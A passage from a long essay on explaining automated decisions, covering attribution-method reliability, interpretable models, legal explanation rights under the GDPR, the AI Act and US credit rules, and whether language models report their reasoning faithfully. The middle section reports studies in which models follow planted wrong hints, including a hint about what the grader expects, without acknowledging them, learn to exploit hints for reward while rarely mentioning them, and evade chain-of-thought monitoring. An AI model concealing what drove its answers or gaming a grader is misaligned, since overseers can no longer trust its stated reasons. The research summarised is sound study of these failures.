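Later work has made the test harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a version with specially made images. The outcome also depends on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps from before and after randomisation had a similarity of 0.963 out of 1, but their most important regions overlapped no more than expected by chance. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that randomising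 the weights of newer networks changed every method's maps moderately or strongly, while scrambling the input's pixels changed most gradient-based maps only slightly.

The test is therefore better for rejecting methods than for approving them. It also takes little compute, and an auditor could adapt it to lending by running the lender's explanation software on a copy of the model with random weights. If the list of reasons stays the same, the reasons do not depend on what the model learned.

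### Twenty-five data scientists

People who use these methods at work often see them conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

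The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and gradients, on four datasets. One of the models was a neural network trained on seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. In 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the facts in largely opposite orders for several defendants. The methods sometimes disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, perhaps because that dataset has 20 input variables.

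Some pairs of methods agreed well, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. We would expect this if most conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) cites work that traces disagreement mainly to correlated inputs and to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. The paper proposes splitting the data into regions where these matter less. In the credit network, this could mean reporting that a missed payment makes no difference to applicants with high debt and decides the outcome for everyone else, which is more useful than any single score for missed payments.

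Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, 12 of them from the interviews, pairs of strongly conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the theory behind a method or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether an explanation matched their intuition. The sample is small, but the reliance on intuition is worrying. Explanations are partly meant to reveal when a model relies on something it shouldn't, and people who prefer the explanation that looks sensible will tend to miss this.

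### Would a higher income help?

An applicant who learns that her income raised her risk score will probably infer that earning more would lower it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such inferences can be no better than guessing when they are based on a family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Methods in this family are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data. They are also linear, so if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

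Suppose a lender scores risk by income alone, the average score is 0.4, and an applicant who earns €30,000 scores 0.6. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It would be 0.2 whether the score rises or falls just above €30,000, because neither her score nor the average depends on the slope there.

The theorem covers models with many inputs under two assumptions. First, the input in question must be able to vary over a range around the applicant's value, and some of the reference data must lie outside the part of that range being studied. Second, the model must come from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple, piecewise straight behaviour elsewhere, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can. Then any rule for inferring local behaviour from attributions satisfies

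sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent, each for the least favourable model in the family. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to exactly 1. The credit network doesn't meet the first assumption because its inputs are yes or no, although its Shapley values were ambiguous for a similar reason.

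Attributions might work better on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They varied each input by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

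The researchers recommend deciding exactly what to test, then running the model many times to test it. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether small changes to ten inputs noticeably affect the output. The test detects a noticeable effect more than 90% of the time and gives no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. For a credit model, 20,000 runs would take very little computation.

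Günther and colleagues, who last revised their paper in November 2026, reach a broader result. They call an explanation informative if it lets someone rule out some way in which the model might behave on other inputs. SHAP is informative for decision trees if their depth is limited, but not otherwise. Gradients are informative only if the slope cannot change too abruptly. An uninformative kind of explanation stays uninformative however many are collected. This standard is strict because it requires certainty, and the researchers leave probable conclusions to future work. Still, it suggests that a lender could easily make its attributions more informative by publishing a limit on its model's complexity alongside each one, such as the maximum depth of its decision trees.

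### Income first or debt first?

A lender that retrains its model may also find that the ranking of reasons has changed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Two equally accurate models can rank these in opposite orders, so a method that ranks them faithfully for each model must either change the order between models or declare a tie. This argument is nearly the whole proof, which the researchers verified with the proof checker Lean. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. To address this, they propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order isn't clear.

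A refusal notice that names income as the main reason explains a decision by the model that the lender actually used. A different model's ranking doesn't make the notice false, so calling it a coin flip goes too far. An average over 25 models would describe none of them. The differences between models' rankings are a bigger problem for general claims, such as "income matters more than debt in predicting default", and for an auditor who assumes that last year's ranking still holds for this year's model.

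### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

Companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act want to know which of these methods to use. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and naming only inputs that influence the output. They asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then changed all of them after reviewing the literature. A legal expert on the team judged how strongly each provision requires each property, and the team used a formula to combine these judgments with the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

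| Provision | Highest score | Second highest |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 (explanations for people affected by a decision) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 |
| Articles 13–14 (information for deployers, human oversight) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV (technical documentation) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 |

Anchors produces a short rule that nearly always leads to the same decision, and RuleSHAP uses SHAP to build a set of rules. LIME received the lowest possible rating for stability because its random sampling can give a different result each time.

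The scores are expert judgements, and Sovrano and colleagues say they can only be used to compare these ten methods, not to prove compliance. The rankings stayed the same when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this did not test the ratings from 1 to 5, which are more debatable. SHAP received a 5 for not leaving out any influential input. Yet it gives zero to both of our applicant's marks if the reference is someone with a missed payment, so whether that rating holds depends on the reference the company later chooses. A company could follow the ranking, pick SHAP, and still give applicants a useless explanation.

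### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can read directly instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. An explanation that matched a model everywhere would be a copy of it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its recipient can't tell where. Günther and colleagues quote her description of post-hoc explanations as "misleading and often wrong". *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* suggests that when the two sides have opposing interests, nobody can verify an explanation supplied by the party under scrutiny from the explanation alone.

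The leading readable models for tables of data are generalised additive models, which have the form

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ...

Each f is a curve that people can plot and inspect. An extended version adds functions of two inputs, such as the −x₁x₂ term in the credit network's score, which is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for the four possible applicants.

Readable models are often nearly as accurate as opaque ones on such data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven datasets, scoring them from 0 to 1. The better of logistic regression and a single decision tree scored 0.015 to 0.042 lower than the best opaque model on five datasets, and 0.098 and 0.19 lower on the other two. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.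 The paper's own benchmark of 16 readable methods on 216 datasets does not test for this trade-off, because it compares the methods only with each other. It found that no readable method is consistently best at classification, so a lender would have to try several.

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), models that combine many small decision trees are generally more accurate than neural networks on tabular data. The same paper notes that additive models lose accuracy where the outcome depends on several inputs acting together. A lender that prefers an opaque model should at least be able to show how much accuracy it would lose on its own data by using a readable one.

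However, Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the curves and contour maps in popular additive models, which are supposed to be readable, are often so irregular that nobody can check them against what experts know. Koike's alternative allows only a few smooth hills and valleys, each for one pair of inputs. Its typical error in predicting bicycle rentals was 66, compared with about 100 for additive models without pairs and 49 for the best model with unrestricted pairs. On a diabetes dataset, none of the additive models did much better than plain logistic regression. Keeping the shapes simple therefore reduced accuracy on the rental data but had almost no effect on the diabetes data, and it is hard to know in advance which result a lender should expect.

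For text and images, there is usually no readable model of comparable accuracy. An additive model works when each input means something by itself, as income does, but a single pixel or word means little without the others. An employer that ranks candidates by their application letters could use a language model to extract facts such as years of experience, then apply a readable scorecard to those facts. Anyone could check the scorecard's arithmetic, but if the language model misread a letter, correct arithmetic would still produce a score based on false information about the candidate.

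## Can a language model state its own reasons?

Suppose a language model misreads an application letter and records four years of experience for a candidate who has six. The employer can ask the model why, and it may answer that two of her jobs overlapped. Unlike a list of attributions, this answer is a propositional explanation in ordinary words. However, it may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match what the model computed.

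Three kinds of text can look like a model's reasons:

- A chain of thought comes before the answer. The model computes each token from the earlier ones, so this text can affect the answer.
- A justification that someone requests afterwards cannot have affected the answer, because it did not exist yet.
- A report on an internal state, such as "I was unsure about the dates", is a claim about the activations themselves.

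### Carrying the 1

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. An attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One handled rough sizes and led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other handled only the last digits, 6 and 9, and led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together these give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

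When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The arithmetic is right, but the model did not reach 95 this way. An engineer who believed the explanation might look for errors in a carrying step that the graph does not contain.

The graph is only an approximation, and Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. But they tested the last-digit path directly. The same "6 + 9" feature helps the model complete the year 1995 in a journal citation. When they replaced it with a "9 + 9" feature, the model wrote 1998.

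We should expect this mismatch from a model trained on human text. People who explain a sum nearly always describe carrying, so a model that predicts their writing well will describe carrying too. It has to learn its own way to add, because no text describes the paths inside its network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests the same explanation. Ordinary training does not check the model's explanation against the paths inside the network, so the model might well describe carrying however it added. Similarly, a model trained on recruiters' letters may cite a lack of relevant experience because recruiters often do.

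Special training may help a model report its reasons accurately. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors. The models then reported those weights accurately, but they may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing the weights in use. The training would help an employer only if the accuracy carried over to decisions whose true weights nobody knows.

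### Planted hints

A chain of thought is more promising because it can contribute to the answer. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, Anthropic's researchers found features for the intermediate step it described. But when they asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. If they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer.

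Most tests of faithfulness examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

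Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models whose weights are public. The hints all pointed to wrong answers, and the models switched to them 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate had little to do with a model's size but varied with the type of hint:

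| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

The models' stated reasoning was least likely to mention social pressure, which is a common influence in an office. If a recruiter writes in her prompt that the director liked a candidate, the model's reasoning might never mention the director's preference.

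The final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the chains of thought did. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who sees only the answer will therefore often miss an influence that the model mentioned in its chain of thought.

These percentages depend on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the original study and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) measured 59% for R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In a companion paper, Young (2026) classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

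The newest replication, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written in its model documentation that the test no longer worked because recent models rarely used the hints, but all 30 models still followed wrong hints some of the time. Models with public weights acknowledged the hints most often. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most others and rarely mentioned them. However, the researchers could see only summaries of the newest closed models' reasoning, which may have omitted some acknowledgements. On current evidence, the acknowledgement rate is roughly 70% for the public models Young tested and much lower for at least one leading closed family.

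*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such tests overstate unfaithfulness, and leaving out a hint does not make the rest of the reasoning false. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models may omit a hint because mentioning it does not help them reach an answer. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithfulness on ordinary questions without planted hints, and finds that reasoning models are more faithful, but not entirely so.

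*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot) reports a more reassuring result. Across 11 models, the rate of using simple hints without acknowledging them was well above the baseline, but models hardly followed hints that required computation. A model that needs to work through a complicated plan may have to do so in writing, where a monitor can read it. The result is less reassuring about discrimination, because a model can use a candidate's name or postcode without any calculation.

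### Injected thoughts

Researchers have no independent record of a model's internal states to compare with its reports, so they create a state themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded Claude's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. In another conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

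Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. The models reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so they were not just reading their own output. Lindsey also requires an introspective report to come from an internal representation of the model's state, rather than from the injection making certain words more likely, but the experiment could not show this directly.

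*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar ability in models with public weights. Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at one strength, with no false alarms. After the researchers removed a direction in its activations linked to refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of control trials. Detecting an injection and naming its content relied on largely separate parts of the network.

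Prompts also matter a great deal. *Latent Introspection* reports that a Qwen model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works. An employer who gets no useful report may have asked the wrong way, but she can't easily tell.

Another, simpler explanation for the successes is that the models detect only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third option, the models could not reliably distinguish manipulated text from injected thoughts.

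Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight smaller models could not tell whether someone had altered their computation. Their reports scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the activations of the two models he checked did contain this information, and a linear probe detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model that he trained to report the changes got all 200 test trials right.

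Two papers from November 2026 leave open whether a language model can state its own reasons. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one they had changed. It was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% at a later one. Guessing would give 11.1%. A probe could locate the change 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights, so success may require only that the change leave a trace that is very easy to detect. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injected pain states changed a model's behaviour, but the model almost never reported them more often than it did in matched controls.

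Even the best of these results concern strong, artificial changes. A model's success at detecting an injected concept is little evidence that it can tell the employer whether an ordinary fact in a letter affected its answer.

### People misreport their reasons too

Holding a model to this standard may seem unfair, because people also misreport their own reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. In later experiments on "choice blindness", people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many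 explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

Lindsey ran a rough counterpart on Claude by inserting the word "bread" into its answer where it didn't fit. When asked about the word, the model replied that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it replied that the word was intended. The model did better than many people, since its reply depended partly on its earlier state, although Lindsey could make the reply wrong by altering that state.

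Courts hear people's reasons every day despite such findings, but they do not simply believe them. In *CHEZ*, the electricity company said it had raised its meters to prevent tampering, and the court wanted proof. A loan officer who testifies can also lose her job for a false account, or face prosecution if she lies under oath. A model faces no comparable penalty, so courts may be justified in treating its reasons differently. Someone at the bank can adopt the model's reason as the bank's own and answer for it, but then she needs grounds for believing it.

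A lawyer can cross-examine the officer about applicants she approved who had the same debts. An auditor can test a model more thoroughly by giving it the same application a thousand times with one fact changed, because the model, unlike a human witness, won't remember the earlier versions. *Position* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which changes the factor described as decisive in the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Questioning the model in conversation is a much weaker test, because its replies depend on how the questions are worded.

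The last difference is that a judge shares a psychology with other people but not with a model. She knows from experience that people hide prejudice and protect their own interests, so she has some idea what to suspect when an account sounds wrong. This experience transfers badly to models. In the addition example, the model gave an entirely human account of a method that wasn't human. A fluent, sensible explanation is therefore weaker evidence of a model's reasons than of a person's, and even for a person it is only modest evidence.

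The objection shows that occasional unfaithfulness doesn't justify ignoring a model's reasons altogether, and that we probably trust human reasons too much. But much of the value of an officer's stated reason is that others can hold her to it in the next case and penalise her if it was a pretext, even if she has little insight into her own mind.

### What a silent file is worth

Suppose a prohibited cue, such as a candidate's ethnicity, swayed 100 of an employer's 1,000 decisions, and the chain of thought never mentions the cue when it had no effect. The value of a file that doesn't mention it depends on how often the model acknowledges cues that did:

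| Acknowledgement rate | Files that don't mention the cue | Affected decisions among them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 930 | 30 (3.2%) |
| 25% | 975 | 75 (7.7%) |
| 2% | 998 | 98 (9.8%) |

Before reading the file, an auditor would put the chance that the cue affected a decision at 10%. At the rate Young found, silence about the cue lowers this to about 3%, which is useful but doesn't rule out an effect. At the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, silence hardly helps. The last row is realistic for some training methods, because Chen and colleagues found that models that had learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time. All these rates come from exam questions, and nobody knows how well they carry over to hiring.

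A chain of thought that does mention the cue is much stronger evidence and should prompt an investigation, even though a mention doesn't prove that the cue decided the outcome. An auditor can reliably check for a mention only if the employer kept the original text, since a summary or the final answer may omit it.

A language model's reports on its internal states deserve almost no weight by themselves. Statements of confidence are a partial exception, because an employer can check whether the model makes more mistakes when it reports low confidence, even without knowing whether the report came from introspection.

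The employer should treat a justification that the model writes afterwards like a suggestion from a colleague who has read the file but did not make the decision. It may be right, and she can test it. If the justification attributes the missing two years to overlapping jobs, she can change the dates in a copy of the letter so that the jobs no longer overlap, then run the model again. If the model still records four years, the overlap was not the reason, or at least not the whole reason, and she should not present it to the candidate as the reason.

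## What explanation is owed to a person affected by an automated decision?

If the employer cannot honestly give the overlapping jobs as its reason, it may still owe the candidate some other explanation. The explanation it owes depends mainly on where she lives and how much a person was involved in the decision. In the European Union, someone subject to a fully automated decision has a right to an explanation, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 on what that explanation must contain. In the United States, an older federal duty to explain covers credit decisions, and Colorado and California will add wider duties on January 1, 2027.

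### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator refused to give an Austrian customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her not creditworthy enough.

Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, apply to automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people affected by such automated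 decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more, and lost in 2019. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. What it sent suggested her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had sent her nothing new.

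She challenged that decision before an administrative court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert thought that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose at least the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much of this the GDPR required.

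### "Actually applied"

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 27, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK, the person affected, was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The Court called this a genuine right, after legal scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation at all.

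The Court reasoned that the explanation must be concise and intelligible because CK needs it to contest the decision. A company therefore cannot meet the duty just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail. A lender that published all its model's weights would fail for the same reason. Some evidence supports the Court's view. In research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, cited by the legal blog Data Protection Report, people who received more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average. But the Court added that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

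The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness, meaning that an explanation must describe the calculation that produced the decision. Dun & Bradstreet had described equal weighting and a good score, but the assessment that led to CK being refused a contract apparently came out differently. If the Viennese court confirms the discrepancy, the company must explain how it reached the real result. By the same logic, a lender could not rely on an attribution averaged over retrained models, because it would describe a group of models rather than the one that made the decision.

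It is less clear how much detail this requires. One paragraph of the judgment requires a description that lets the customer understand which of her data the company used. Read alone, that could mean a list of input variables. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used those data. The press release is not binding, but its reading fits the rest of the judgment better, because a list of inputs does not explain a procedure.

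### What if her data had been different?

As one example, the Court said the Viennese court could find it transparent enough to tell CK to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but it need not be limited to the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

In the small credit network, the lender could write to the applicant with a missed payment and high debt, "We would have refused you for either the missed payment or the high debt alone, but would have approved you if you had neither." This statement is exactly true, and the lender can establish it with four runs of the model. The applicant can also contest it, for instance by proving that she never missed the payment.

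This kind of explanation is weak because the company chooses which changes to report. With 30 input variables, it could report the effect of a higher income and leave out the effect of the applicant's postcode. The Court said only that a national court could accept such an explanation, so a company that reports a convenient selection could still have its explanation rejected. It would be better to report the effect of every variable that the applicant might reasonably dispute, along with any combination of changes that reverses the decision.

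CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, calls information about such changes a good method. Data Protection Report is more doubtful about opaque models, for which it expects these explanations to take time and money and says they may still be approximate. This worry seems exaggerated for credit models. Each run takes almost no time or money, and the result is exact for the file that the lender changed. The explanation becomes approximate when the lender generalises from a few runs, for example by saying "a higher income would have helped". The concern is more serious for a language model that reads application letters, because there is no fixed list of things to change.

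### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the customer may see. Protecting a secret can justify withholding part of the information, but not all of it.

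This arrangement also helps with the Viennese court's worry that a company could send CK a false explanation if she cannot check it. The judgment did not adopt the expert's proposal to send her a year of other people's scores, but an authority that receives the formula and the scores can compare them with what the company told her.

Whether this works depends on the authority. Data Protection Report asks how a regulator or judge would protect the secret and whether they would have the expertise to understand it. Dun & Bradstreet's factor values would probably fit in a spreadsheet that an expert could check in a day or so. A neural network is harder to understand, but testing it would not be much harder if the authority obtained a working copy and CK's data.

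### The agency and the company that relied on it

The phone operator refused CK, but Dun & Bradstreet calculated her score. In an earlier case, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions. SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that person's behaviour from the group's behaviour, according to Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention*.

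On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument. It held that calculating a score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it in deciding whether to offer someone a contract. Otherwise, the person could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would say that it had refused nobody. The Court had put CK's case on hold until it decided this one.

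National authorities and courts still have to apply both rulings. The National Law Review predicted that the SCHUFA judgment would raise doubts about a German provision on the use of scores. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint with the Swedish data protection authority, demanding an explanation of how Swedbank calculates mortgage rates. Data Protection Report listed the complaint as pending in March 2025. The Court left largely open how much detail "procedure and principles" requires, and cases like this should clarify that.

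Even after SCHUFA, the GDPR right does not apply to every decision that involves a model. A recruiter who reads a model's ranking, studies the letters herself and sometimes overrules the ranking has not made a solely automated decision.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some of these mixed decisions. Under Article 86, the person affected can ask the deployer, such as the employer or bank using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The duty to explain falls on the deployer rather than the provider that built the system.

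Article 86 applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one for hiring or assessing creditworthiness. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She does not need to show that a machine decided alone. If another EU law already gives her the same right, Article 86 does not apply, so CK would still have relied on the GDPR.

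The article requires less information about the model than the GDPR does. A recruiter could explain the system's role by saying that it ranked 200 letters, she read the top 20, and the candidate came 74th. The main elements of the decision would include the reason for that rank, at least if the recruiter never opened the candidate's letter. CDBF suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment could help courts interpret this right too.

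It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. But Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027. Article 86 therefore seems to depend on a classification that does not yet apply.

A candidate could argue that the list in Annex III already exists, that her employer's system is on it, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 as well if they had wanted to. The employer could reply that a listed system is high-risk only under the classification rules, which exempt some listed systems, such as ones that perform only a narrow procedural task. Without those rules, nobody can say which listed systems are high-risk. The employer's reading fits the wording better, though it leaves the right without effect for 16 months. Until the European Commission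 or a court settles the point, preparing explanations now is the safer choice for a deployer, which already owes them under the GDPR for decisions without real human involvement.

### Principal reasons for refusing credit

The United States has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to give an applicant the specific principal reasons for turning her down, or to tell her that she can ask for them. The lender must usually do this within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice has to name the factors the lender actually used, so the lender may not just write that she failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low.

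The official commentary on Regulation B accepts different methods of picking the principal reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. Or it may compare her with all applicants. Suppose a scorecard has two factors and a pass mark of 50, and the applicant scores 30:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
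|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 16 | 6 | 24 | 14 |

The first comparison makes payment history the main reason, and the second makes length of residence. Shapley values depend on the reference in the same way. The lender can list both factors when there are only two, but with 30 factors and room for about four reasons, the most that would be helpful according to the commentary, the method can determine which reasons the applicant sees. A neural network does not assign points to each factor, so the lender must first choose how to calculate them.

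In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate those explanations are.

The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The legal duty hardly changed, because the circular only interpreted a statute and a regulation that remain binding, and neither has an exception for complicated models. A refused applicant can still sue a lender that gives no reasons or false ones. But lenders have lost a clear statement of how the Bureau interprets the law, and they have less reason to expect an investigation if their attributions are poor.

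These rules do not help a rejected job candidate. Federal law requires an employer to notify her if it relied on a consumer report, such as a background check from an agency, but the employer has no general duty to tell her why a model ranked her low.

### Colorado: thirty days

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers hiring, lending, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. The governor approved the bill on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect.

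If an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must write to her within 30 days. The notice must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and explain her rights. It must also tell her how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used.

She can then correct factual errors in the data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An applicant whose file wrongly records a missed payment can have the record changed, but cannot demand a different score. To challenge the score, she needs the second right, to meaningful human review and reconsideration. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, look at the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information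 to understand the principal factors behind that output. The deployer has to offer all this only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is a wide exception for a company that processes thousands of applications a day.

The Act does not expressly require reasons, but the Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the letter to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but "internal standards" would not. If a reason was a score, such as an 82 out of 100 for the risk of damaging a flat, the letter must disclose the score and the data behind it. If one fact led to automatic refusal, the letter must name that fact. Under the draft, a deployer who cannot explain how the system influenced the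 decision, or cannot accurately give the principal reasons for that influence, would not comply.

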